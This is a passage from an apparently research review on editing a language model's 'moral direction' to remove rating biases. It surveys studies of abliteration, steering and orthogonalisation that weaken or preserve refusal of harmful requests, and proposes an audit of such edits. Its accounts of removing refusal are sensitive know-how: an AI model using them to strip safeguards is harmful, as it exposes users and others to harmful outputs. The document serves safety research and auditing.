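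Both explanations are therefore partly right. A large disturbance in any direction can make a model refuse less often. But the direction must also matter, because size alone doesn't explain why JSON steering is less damaging than compliance steering, or why steering toward one trait increases harmful answers while steering toward another reduces them.

Merely disturbing the activations is probably a minor risk of a moral edit. If the moral component were a tenth of an activation's length, double ablation would change the activation by a fifth of its length, less than the additions in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The change could be larger if the offset shared by all texts lies partly along the moral direction. Otherwise, the main danger comes from altering the information that the moral direction contains.

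### Effects across nine kinds of behaviour

Counting refusals would also miss changes in other behaviour that matters for safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark that covers nine perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with hateful statements
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer an ambiguous question
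- hallucinations that contradict a given text
- hallucinations that add unsupported facts
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers honesty and common misconceptions
- normative judgment, which covers moral dilemmas and political views

They steered three models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to change one of the first five and measured what happened to the rest. They call the side effects entanglement and measure them as

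entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as side effects, so a high figure does not always mean the model got worse.

Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whichever perspective the researchers targeted. These changes exceeded 10% in Llama and were about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a developer who checked an edited model only on reasoning tests would miss the larger changes.

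Removing refusal worsened moral judgment by up to 26%. The damage was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen2.5 7B. Reblitz-Richardson had found a similar contrast between these two models using different questions, which makes it more likely that refusal and morality are more closely connected in Llama than in Qwen.

Some edits meant to reduce hallucination shifted one model's political leaning to the right by as much as 25%, and others shifted a different model's to the left by as much as 28%. An edit meant to stop Llama from contradicting a given text also made it partly compliant with harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgment, even though the researchers had restricted the edit to prompts that resembled its target.

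Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models pack more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions, which would force the directions to overlap. Their benchmark shows that edits made for other purposes can damage moral judgment. They measure moral judgment but never steer it, so they don't test whether editing it damages refusal.

### Market forecasts by models that cannot refuse

Removing refusal can change a model's decisions even on tasks where there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with share price forecasts. (Abliteration is a popular name for editing a model's weights to remove refusal.) The models read the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made five predictions per company per week for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400.

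Fafuła collected 21,600 decisions from a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each with and without refusal removed. The unedited models never refused the task. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market's rise over the period can't explain the difference, because both versions of each model saw the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the models had real skill at forecasting.

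When asked to criticise their own decisions, the edited models also used fewer words of doubt and more concessions such as "although". Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The average change in Gemma is tiny, although Fafuła stresses that the two models moved in opposite directions. However, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that cutoff after seeing the data.

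The data clearly confirmed only one of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions, the one about optimism. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism might be a general shift toward positive answers, with no special connection to markets. That would fit the link between pleasantness and refusal in Llama.

The result is good evidence that these edited models decide differently from the originals, but weaker evidence that losing the refusal direction is the reason. The same person produced both edited models, by a procedure that is not fully public, and the study has no comparison with a random edit to the weights. An earlier pilot suggested a loss of doubt that the cleaner experiment only partly reproduced, apparently because the two versions of the model had been compressed with different software.

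### Correcting one bias and worsening another

The grammar correction is an attempt to remove a bias. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) examined how such attempts affect other biases. They applied four methods to ten models, targeting one type of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measuring all four types each time. Two of the methods project out a bias direction, at either one layer or the last five.

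Their main score combines fairness with coherence:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation of a text to an irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The edits significantly improved the score for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, but they significantly worsened the scores for untargeted biases in 31.5% of measurements.

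A model's score can fall even when its bias decreases. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit eliminates the preference for stereotypes (S = 50) but reduces L to 70, the score falls to 70. But Chand and colleagues found many cases in which the preference for stereotypes itself fell for the targeted group and rose for another.

Projection did especially poorly. It reduced the targeted stereotype in 35% of experiments when applied at one layer and in 42.5% when applied at five, while an edit with no systematic effect would do so in about half. Reversing the moral direction did achieve its purpose, but the control ratings for that edit could not have detected side effects like those of the stereotype edits, which fell on biases closely related to the targeted ones.

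### When a model stops noticing race

A model can also become less cautious because it no longer recognises what a prompt is about. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained to be a safe assistant. It tested each model for racial stereotypes explicitly, by asking whether it agreed that "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet, and implicitly, by asking it to match the words.

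| Version | Agrees with the stereotype when asked | Makes the stereotypical match |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Assistant | 8.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would make the stereotypical match about half the time. Safety training had therefore almost eliminated the model's explicit bias but increased the bias in its associations. When the prompts used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant made the stereotypical match only 38.5% of the time.

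To find out why, the researchers used the smaller Llama 3 8B and copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The assistant's activations favoured colour, while the base model's favoured neither strongly. Sun, Mao and colleagues conclude that the assistant did not represent the task as possibly about race, so its safety behaviour was not triggered.

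Matching "black" with a revolver may not reflect a racial stereotype if the model interprets "black" as a colour, since many revolvers are black. The matches barely changed when the prompt specified colours (93.6%). This casts doubt on how much racial bias the task measures in the assistant, although it supports the claim that the model was not interpreting "black" as a race.

The intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers took activations for "black" and "white" from a prompt explicitly about race and inserted them into the matching task. This reduced stereotypical matches in the 8B assistant from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in early layers. Strengthening the racial meaning of these words in the model's activations made its answers less biased, though still far from neutral.

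The parallel with a moral edit is only partial, because the loss of awareness came from ordinary safety training rather than from removing a direction. But the order matches the third premise, in which a model first recognizes harm and its caution depends on that recognition. An edit meant to improve a model's grammar ratings by making it less sensitive to wrongdoing could leave its ability to refuse intact but remove the signal it uses to decide when to refuse.

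## Ways to remove a bias and keep the harm signal

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has a fault much like the grammar bias, because in both cases irrelevant alarming content distorts the response. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove this fault without weakening refusals of harmful requests. Their method is the closest precedent for a safer moral edit.

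### Removing false refusals but not true ones

Wang and colleagues built two directions by subtracting means. The true-refusal direction r is the difference between harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. The false-refusal direction w is the difference between harmless requests that sound harmful and ordinary harmless ones. The model tends to refuse both kinds of alarming request, so r and w overlap. With r scaled to length 1, they subtracted the overlap from w:

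w′ = w − (w·r)r

This step, called orthogonalisation, makes w′ perpendicular to r. The next step was to project w′ out of the activations. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal, r | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
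| False refusal, w | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Orthogonalised, w′ | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Removing w made the model answer nearly half of the harmful requests, even though w came entirely from harmless ones. Orthogonalising w first avoided almost all of this damage but lost about 40% of the gain on OR-Bench-Hard. The last XSTest figure may be wrong, because the paper gives 42.4% elsewhere for what seems to be the same test. The two figures add up to 100, so one of them is probably a refusal rate.

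The method also worked in four other models, though it weakened refusal slightly in two. On one set of 128 harmful requests, a classifier found that Llama 2 7B answered about five more after the edit and Llama 3 8B about four more, while Gemma 7B and Llama 2 70B answered slightly fewer. Part of the success may come from where the edit was made. Wang and colleagues chose the most effective of many candidate directions, and in Llama 3 8B the one they chose after orthogonalisation came from a much later layer.

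Subtracting only part of the overlap makes the model more permissive. With full orthogonalisation, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish. With slightly weaker orthogonalisation, it answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and when the orthogonalisation was weaker still, it gave instructions without the warning. Harmful requests also became more likely to succeed, but the increase was much smaller in Llama 2 13B, where the two directions seem to have been well separated from the start.

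Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, later repeated the method on three models and scored their safety on two sets of harmful requests. All six scores fell slightly, by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, questioned whether false refusal has a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction depended on the task, such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. They compared removing the general refusal direction with an edit fitted to each task.

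| Edit | False refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| General refusal direction removed | 25% | 20% |
| Edit fitted to the task | 0% | 30% |

The fitted edit was clearly better, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. This is worrying for a grammar checker, because rating the grammar of a sentence about a murder is much like translating it. The comparison did not include an orthogonalised direction, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

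### Orthogonalising the moral direction

A developer could treat the moral direction v the same way, replacing r with the harmfulness direction u, which is more important to protect.

In the earlier example, v = (1, 0), u = (−0.3, 0.954), and their dot product is −0.3. Subtracting the overlap gives

v − (v·u)u = (1, 0) + 0.3(−0.3, 0.954) = (0.91, 0.286)

Dividing by the length, 0.954, gives the unit vector v′ = (0.954, 0.3). The harmful request (−4, 3) has a component of −2.92 along v′, and projecting this out gives

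(−4, 3) + 2.92(0.954, 0.3) = (−1.22, 3.87)

Its harm reading is still 4.06, but its moral score has moved from −4 to −1.22. The table compares this edit with others, including a slanted projection explained below.

| Edit | Harmful request: moral score | Harmful request: harm reading | Harmless request: moral score | Harmless request: harm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 4.06 | 1 | −0.30 |
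| Projecting out v | 0 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Projecting out v′ | −1.22 | 4.06 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Double ablation along v′ | 1.56 | 4.06 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Slanted projection | 0 | 4.06 | 0 | −0.30 |

Removing v′ leaves about a quarter of the moral difference between the two requests. The remaining moral score is always the harm reading multiplied by the cosine between v and u, here 4.06 × −0.3 = −1.22. The remaining bias is therefore largest for texts about serious harm. A grammar checker edited this way might score a sentence about a broken promise fairly but still mark down one about a massacre.

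This could be a major drawback for the direction in *Value Entanglement*, which probably contrasts severe harm with protection from it. The more that direction overlaps with harm, the less of it remains to remove after orthogonalisation. Double ablation along v′ also preserves the harm reading while still reversing the moral scores, which matters because single ablation did not work reliably for Cho and colleagues.

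A slanted, or oblique, projection can remove the whole moral score. *LEACE* illustrates this with four points, (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), where only the first and third have some concept. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the concept with an average squared change of 2. Replacing the second coordinate with a copy of the first also erases it, but with an average squared change of only 1. Holstege and colleagues use an oblique projection to protect a chosen task. It removes the covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept but leaves the activations' covariance with the task unchanged.

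A similar projection in the moral example sends (−4, 3) to (0, 4.26). This sets the moral score to zero and raises the second coordinate just enough to keep the harm reading unchanged. The more the moral and harm directions overlap, the more the second coordinate has to change. For each unit of moral score removed, it changes by 0.31 when the cosine between the directions has magnitude 0.3, and by 2.06 when the magnitude is 0.9. If the two directions coincide, no such projection exists.

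Even a perfect projection of this kind may leave some bias. Dangerous acts are usually wrong, so the protected harm signal still gives later layers a good indication of which sentences describe wrongs. If the model scores a sentence lower because it describes danger, protecting the harm signal also preserves that part of the bias.

### What one protected reading leaves exposed

Orthogonalisation preserves the reading along u at the edited layer, but later layers may detect harm along unmeasured directions or through nonlinear combinations of directions. Harms also do not all share one direction, so an edit that protects a direction built from violent requests could still weaken the response to privacy violations. A developer could orthogonalise against several harm directions, but each one may reduce how much of the moral direction the edit removes, leaving more of the bias.

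This protection can be limited. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their steering vectors, they prevented only a small part of the damage. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* gives a more extreme case, using a fixed linear harm detector to train models that lacked a refusal mechanism. The models' activations moved across the detector's boundary but still encoded harm linearly, and the models continued to write mostly harmful text. A harm reading on the desired side of a boundary therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour. A moral edit would cause this mismatch only by accident, though, because it is not optimised against the detector as these models were.

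### Matching the unedited model on chosen requests

Instead of protecting a direction, a developer can specify examples on which the edit should change nothing. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, did this for steering vectors, searching for a vector that minimises

(distance from the steered model on ordinary prompts)² + λ × (distance from the unedited model on harmful prompts)²

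The distances are between activations several layers after the edit, and λ sets the weight given to safety. The search used just 32 prompts of each kind. Because it compares activations at this later point, the search can capture nonlinear effects in the layers in between, which orthogonalisation does not account for.

Steering Qwen2.5 7B toward corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised its rate of harmful answers from 28.7% to 45.0%. Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector did not fully restore safety in Qwen, and in Llama 3.1 8B it weakened the intended effect. The optimised vectors kept that effect and reduced harmful answers to about the unsteered rate or lower.

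A moral edit would need a modified version of this method. Aravindan and colleagues optimise a fixed vector that they add to every activation, but correcting the grammar bias means moving good and bad sentences by different amounts. A developer would have to optimise a projection so that the edited model matches the corrected model on grammar ratings and the unedited model on harmful requests. Each new edit would need its own optimisation, and the protection might not extend to requests unlike the chosen examples.

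The two goals can also conflict. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of steering a model to reply in another language. Its refusals should then be in that language too, but matching the unedited model on harmful prompts would push them back toward English. Similarly, if grammar ratings and refusals depend on the same moral signal, a single edit may not be able to meet both goals.

### Limiting the layer, the token or the task

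Research on a related bias suggests a way to choose the layer where an edit acts. Models tend to judge an argument logically valid when its conclusion is believable, much as they judge a sentence grammatical when it describes a good deed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) subtracted a plausibility vector from a validity vector and added the result to the model's activations. Adding it was not enough on its own, so the researchers looked for a layer where the bias shrank and accuracy fell by no more than 5%. In many cases the bias nearly disappeared and accuracy improved. A developer making a moral edit could choose a layer the same way, with a limit on lost refusals instead of lost accuracy, but there may be no suitable layer if the bias and the harm signal are strongest in the same one.

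In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered activations only at the last token of the input. In Qwen2.5 7B, this cut their measure of the bias from 5.4 to 1.0 and left accuracy at about 90%. But without worked examples, no fixed steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B.

They therefore made the edit depend on the input. The software found stored arguments with similar activations and chose the steering direction based on whether most of them were valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. However, the lookup predicts whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model must answer, so some of the gain may come from the lookup rather than better reasoning. For grammar, it would be safer to make the edit depend on the task rather than the answer.

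Detecting the task seems easy, at least when users phrase it in a standard way. Maskey and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise five tasks from Llama's activations. The classifiers were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by the sixth. A company with a dedicated grammar or pricing tool doesn't need a detector, since its software can turn the edit on for that tool alone.

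Making an edit depend on a prompt's content is riskier. Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a refusal direction only when a prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen type of prompt. *HARC* reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised false refusals on XSTest from 10.9% to 28.3% and lowered the average score on capability tests from 66.8% to 55.9%. If a condition wrongly left a moral edit on during a dangerous request, the edit could weaken a justified refusal.

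Some language tasks are harmful in themselves. Maskey and colleagues' examples of requests a model should refuse include one to make a call for bombing civilian infrastructure more persuasive. A writing assistant with the moral edit turned on could receive such a request. A tool that returns only a number between −10 and 10 has much less opportunity to do harm, even if the edit has badly damaged its harm signal. Using the edit only in such a tool is probably the safest way to use it.

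### Correcting the ratings or retraining the model

A developer can also correct the ratings afterward and leave the activations alone. The model rates each sentence for both grammar and morality, and the software calculates

corrected rating = grammar rating − b × moral rating

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts grammar ratings from moral ratings on a set of test sentences. The method suits Qwen2.5 7B because its moral ratings are accurate and hardly depend on grammar.

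The correlations that Cho and colleagues published are enough to estimate the benefit. Let g be the model's grammar rating, m its moral rating and t the human grammar rating. After the correction, the correlation with human ratings would be

(r(g,t) − r(g,m) × r(m,t)) / √(1 − r(g,m)²)

For Qwen2.5 7B, this is (.72 − .46 × .06) / √(1 − .46²), or about .78, up from .72. The same calculation for price gives about .44, up from .30 but below the .55 that double ablation reached at its best layer. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because they assume a straight-line bias and fit b to the same sentences they evaluate. The correction also requires two ratings per sentence, and b may differ for other kinds of text. But the correction doesn't change the model, so it can't weaken refusal.

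Other methods change the model through training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds a contrastive learning stage that moves the model's representations of seemingly toxic prompts away from those of truly toxic ones. Chen and colleagues combine contrastive learning with a form of orthogonalisation during training. Their method takes the weight updates for alarming but harmless requests and removes the components that lie along the main directions of the updates for harmful requests.

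The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. The safety score covers four benchmarks, and the knowledge score is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Method | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Safety score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5% | 99.8% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 97.9% | 47.0% |
| *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* | 67.9% | 97.7% | 46.5% |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | 73.0% | 96.5% | 44.1% |
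| Chen and colleagues | 77.0% | 98.6% | 46.8% |

The paper's own method did best, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples produced most of the gain, so good examples seem to matter more than the method. For value entanglement, the equivalent would be to train on sentences in which morality, grammar and price vary independently. Every approach in the table reduced safety on this measure, so a retrained grammar checker would still need testing on harmful requests.

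The simplest alternative may be to use a different model, since several show little confusion between morality and grammar without any edit. For example, Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings correlate at .04 with human moral ratings and .95 with human grammar ratings.

### Tying refusal to harm

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, strengthens the link that a moral edit might break. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, while harmless requests activate neither. For a harmful request, training minimises

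max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where p is the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction, q is the cosine for the refusal direction, and m is a margin that both should reach. Training applies the same rule to a second pair of directions, taken from the start of the model's reply. The researchers added this pair because models often recognised harmful content while writing it, even when they had failed to recognise the request as harmful.

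The average rate of harmful answers across four kinds of disguised request fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. False refusals on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen, and average capability scores barely changed.

The coupling may protect refusal from a moral edit, depending on what the edit damages. If the edit weakened the refusal direction but left the harm signal intact, a coupled model should be safer, because harm would activate refusal more reliably. The margin could also help, because the edit would have to weaken refusal more before it failed.

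If the edit weakens the harm signal, coupling could make matters worse. Suppose the refusal direction was perpendicular to both v and u, so projecting out v left the refusal reading unchanged. If coupling turned the refusal direction halfway toward u, its cosine with v would become −0.3/√2, or about −0.21. For a request with a moral score of −4, projecting out v would then lower the refusal reading by 0.85, and double ablation would lower it by 1.70. A model that had refused for several reasons might also come to rely more on the harm signal.

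The edit could also weaken the harm signal before it reaches the coupled layers. HARC trains the coupling in late layers, but reversing the moral direction improved ratings most in the middle layers. The second pair of directions might not help either, because Cho and colleagues applied their edit at every token.

An edit in the middle layers may be less likely to alter both the harmfulness and refusal directions in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions overlap strongly in Llama's middle layers, whereas in Qwen their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. An edit in Qwen's middle layers could still weaken refusal by damaging the harm signal.

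*HARC* acknowledges that defences of this kind "lose their anchor" when the model no longer recognises harm. Coupling a model after a permanent moral edit might work better than coupling it before, because training would then measure the harmfulness direction in the edited activations. This would help only if the edit leaves a usable harm signal. The coupling is also fragile, since a modest amount of further training on harmful examples undid it.

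## How to audit an edit of this kind

Only tests of the edited model can show whether the protections a developer built into an edit worked. An audit has to measure both harm recognition and refusal, since either can fail without the other. Each test should compare the edited model with the original on the same prompts.

### One fixed setting

Before testing, the developer should use one set of prompts to choose the layer, strength and kind of ablation, then keep them fixed for every test. Otherwise each test may be run on a different model. Cho and colleagues got their best price result by comparing 28 layers, but the best layer for price may not be the best for grammar or the safest for refusal.

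Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, applied this rule to steering. They chose each method's strength on calibration data and kept it fixed for every later test. A method then had to pass three gates: produce the intended behaviour reliably, lower general ability by no more than 2 percentage points, and keep at least 80% of its effect under whichever change to the prompts' wording, answer format or encoding weakened it most.

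Ding and colleagues reported results on all three gates for eight combinations of model and method that steered toward refusal. All eight failed the gate for intended behaviour, four lost too much general ability, and seven failed when the prompts changed. One combination kept 97.6% of its effect on average but only 65.3% in the worst case, so reporting only the average would have hidden the failure.

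The 80% rule favours methods that had little effect to begin with, because it measures the share of the normal result that remains in the worst case. The only combination to pass, in Gemma 7B, gave the intended answer with a probability of 0.58 normally and 0.48 in the worst case. A combination in Llama 2 7B failed because it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is still higher than Gemma's 0.48. A safety audit should therefore report absolute results. It should also give the unedited model the same altered prompts, because the worst cases all came from encoded questions with two possible answers, where a probability near 0.5 may just mean that the model couldn't read the question.

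*FaithSteer-BENCH* does not check whether an edit made for another purpose weakens refusal, so an audit of a moral edit needs to add that gate.

### The tests in order

The order below starts with the purpose of the edit and moves toward behaviour that is harder to test.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or price ratings of new sentences | The edit reduces the bias | Any effect on safety |
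| Moral ratings of deeds | The model can still say which deeds are wrong | Whether it applies this to requests |
| Stated judgment of whether a request could cause harm | The model can report harm when asked | Whether it notices harm unprompted |
| Harm read from the activations | The information survives the edit | Whether refusal uses it |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model declines openly harmful requests | Why it declines |
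| Refusal of harmless requests that sound alarming | The edit has not made the model refuse indiscriminately | Whether it recognises real harm |
| Harm that depends on context or builds up over several steps | The model connects information across a conversation | Combinations outside the test |
| General ability | The edit has not broken the model | Damage to moral judgment or refusal |

If the edit does not reduce the bias on new sentences, the audit can stop. Worse moral ratings are a warning but not a reason to stop, because double ablation lowered Qwen2.5 7B's agreement with people about right and wrong even where it worked as intended.

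To check stated harm judgments, the auditor should ask about each request twice, swapping the words that mean "harmful" and "harmless" the second time. As in the reply-inversion test, this distinguishes a change in judgment from a preference for agreeable words.

An auditor needs two detectors to measure harm recognition from the activations. The first is a harm direction fitted to the original model and left unchanged, which shows whether later layers still receive the signal in the form they learned to use. The second is a linear classifier fitted to the edited model, which shows whether the information survives in any linear form. After double ablation, the new classifier could still detect harm when the old direction no longer does. The auditor should apply both detectors to the edited layer and to later layers, which may repair the signal or damage it further.

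The auditor should report both the average harm score and how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones, since a uniform fall in the scores can weaken refusal without reducing the separation.

An audit should report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) subtracts the harmless rate from the harmful rate. In six languages with little text online, one steering method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 33% to 89%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 88%, so the difference shrank from about 27 percentage points to 1.

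Testing harm in context requires pairs of conversations that end with the same words. For example, the model should answer a question about which medicines are dangerous together if the user has mentioned caring for a parent, but refuse if the user has talked about wanting to hurt a parent. For harm that builds up over several steps, each request should look ordinary on its own, and the auditor should record where the model stops helping. The tests should also include harmful requests with mild wording. When Aziz and colleagues tested harm classifiers on Indonesian requests, most of the remaining errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less blunt than in requests about weapons.

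The audit should also cover every language the model will be used in. The unedited Qwen2.5 7B refused 89.5% of a set of harmful requests in English, 66.3% of their translations into Hindi and 4.4% in Amharic. A moral edit might first cause a noticeable drop in refusals in a language like Hindi, where the model probably refuses many requests only narrowly. Refusals in Amharic can't drop much further because the model already refuses so few requests.

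General ability comes last because it is the weakest evidence about safety. *SteeringSafety* found that reasoning scores barely changed while social behaviour and moral judgment shifted, and the study of market forecasts found that models' decisions changed on a task they never refused.

### When fewer refusals mean something else

In a study of political censorship, mostly in Chinese models, Frank shows how a refusal count can mislead. He asked the models about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and recorded how often they refused and how closely their answers followed the Chinese government's account. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

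| Model | Release | Refusals in Chinese | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Counting only refusals would make the newest model look the least censored, although its answers followed the official line most closely. The numbers are rough, since each model answered only 16 Chinese prompts and the judge tends to flag political evasion where people don't. But the models gave neutral answers to matching questions about Western events, so the contrast is probably real.

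A drop in refusals after an edit can be misleading, because the model may give wrong answers instead. When Frank suppressed the direction for political sensitivity in Qwen3 8B, the model stopped refusing but began describing the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event, another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Three other models made no such substitutions. Frank concludes that Qwen3 8B stores knowledge of these events along the same direction as their sensitivity.

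For a moral edit, the auditor should sort replies to harmful requests into refusals, useful help, useless or incoherent answers, and answers that redirect the user to something safe. A drop in refusals is much less worrying if the model redirects users to something safe instead of giving them useful help. The refusal rate could also stay the same while the remaining answers change from vague to detailed.

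Frank ranks evidence about what a direction represents in four levels. The weakest is that a classifier separates the texts it was trained on. The second is that the classifier also works on a topic left out of training, and the third is that editing the direction changes the model's behaviour. The strongest is the details of the errors the edit causes, which help show what else the direction carried. Evidence for the moral direction reaches the third level, but nobody has examined how the edited model fails on harmful requests.

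### Four patterns of recognition and refusal

Comparing the harm tests with the refusal test, request by request, gives four patterns, which call for different repairs.

| Recognition of harm | Refusal | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | The edit did no visible damage | None, but stronger edits and other languages may reveal a thin margin |
| Intact | Lost | The model detects harm but does not act on it | Restore the link to refusal, or let a detector block the reply |
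| Lost | Intact | The model refuses because of wording or habit | Make the edit more selective, even though refusals look normal |
| Lost | Lost | The edit damaged the signal that refusal depends on | Withdraw the edit or confine it to a narrow tool |

A model that refuses without recognising harm is the easiest to mistake for a safe one. If it reacts only to alarming words, it should refuse harmless requests that contain them and answer harmful requests that avoid them. The auditor can test for this by rewording the prompts. Strengthening refusal would be the wrong repair because it would add false refusals without restoring the model's ability to recognise harm.

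When the edited model neither recognizes harm nor refuses harmful requests, a separate model that reads only the text is a safer backup than a detector that reads the edited activations.

Aziz and colleagues found many cases in which the harm signal survived but the model didn't refuse. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in the six with the least text online, which include Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction computed from the ten widely used languages still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in those six, usually with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the lower refusal rate wasn't simply due to a failure to understand the requests.

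Harmful requests in the six languages scored lower along the direction, so they were less likely to reach the range where the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and these languages needed a larger addition than the others. The direction may partly measure refusal, because Aziz and colleagues read it at the final token. But it can't measure refusal alone if it separates requests that the model mostly answers.

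They then built a repair that used a classifier to label each request, added the harm direction to harmful requests and projected it out of harmless ones, as labelled by the classifier. With 32 examples of each kind per language, refusals in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The next table shows the outcomes for harmful requests after the repair.

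| Model | Labelled harmful, refused | Labelled harmful, not refused | Labelled harmless, refused | Labelled harmless, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% |

Most of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed, so a better threshold or classifier would help. About two thirds of Qwen's were requests that the classifier had caught but the model still answered after the software strengthened the harm signal, and a better classifier would not fix those. A developer could not have determined from refusal rates alone which repair each model needed.

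The labels come from the added classifier rather than the model's own judgment, so the table only approximates the four patterns. An auditor of a moral edit should compare the labels with the model's stated judgments of the same requests.

### Controls

Projecting out a random direction is too weak a control for a moral edit, because activations usually have only a tiny component along it. A fairer control for double ablation uses the moral component to set the size and a random unit direction r to set the direction:

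moral edit: h − 2(h·v)v

control: h − 2(h·v)r

The reflection and the control both move the activation by exactly 2|h·v|. The match is imperfect because the control usually lengthens the activation slightly, while the reflection keeps its length the same. If the moral component is a tenth of the activation's length, the control increases that length by about 2%.

Comparing the moral edit with the removal of one random direction is not enough, because random directions differ in their effects. If the moral direction were no different from a random one, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that removing it lowered refusals more than removing any of 19 random directions.

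The audit also needs a meaningful direction that has nothing to do with morality. Frank used sentiment, formality and a random direction as controls, and the largest change in political refusals ranged from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points across five models. He describes the 8.3-point change as one prompt changing, but refusals rose from 3 to 7 out of 48. For a moral edit, a valence direction built from sentences without moral content would be especially informative. If reversing valence lowers refusals as much as reversing morality does, the loss may come from the pleasantness mixed into the moral direction.

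Single and double ablation need separate tests, as do strengths above the one the developer plans to use. In Frank's tests on Qwen3 8B, most refusals remained at the weakest of five strengths, which was equivalent to double ablation. They disappeared at a middle strength, and the output lost coherence at the highest. Testing beyond the planned strength shows how close the model is to a sudden collapse like the one under truthfulness steering.

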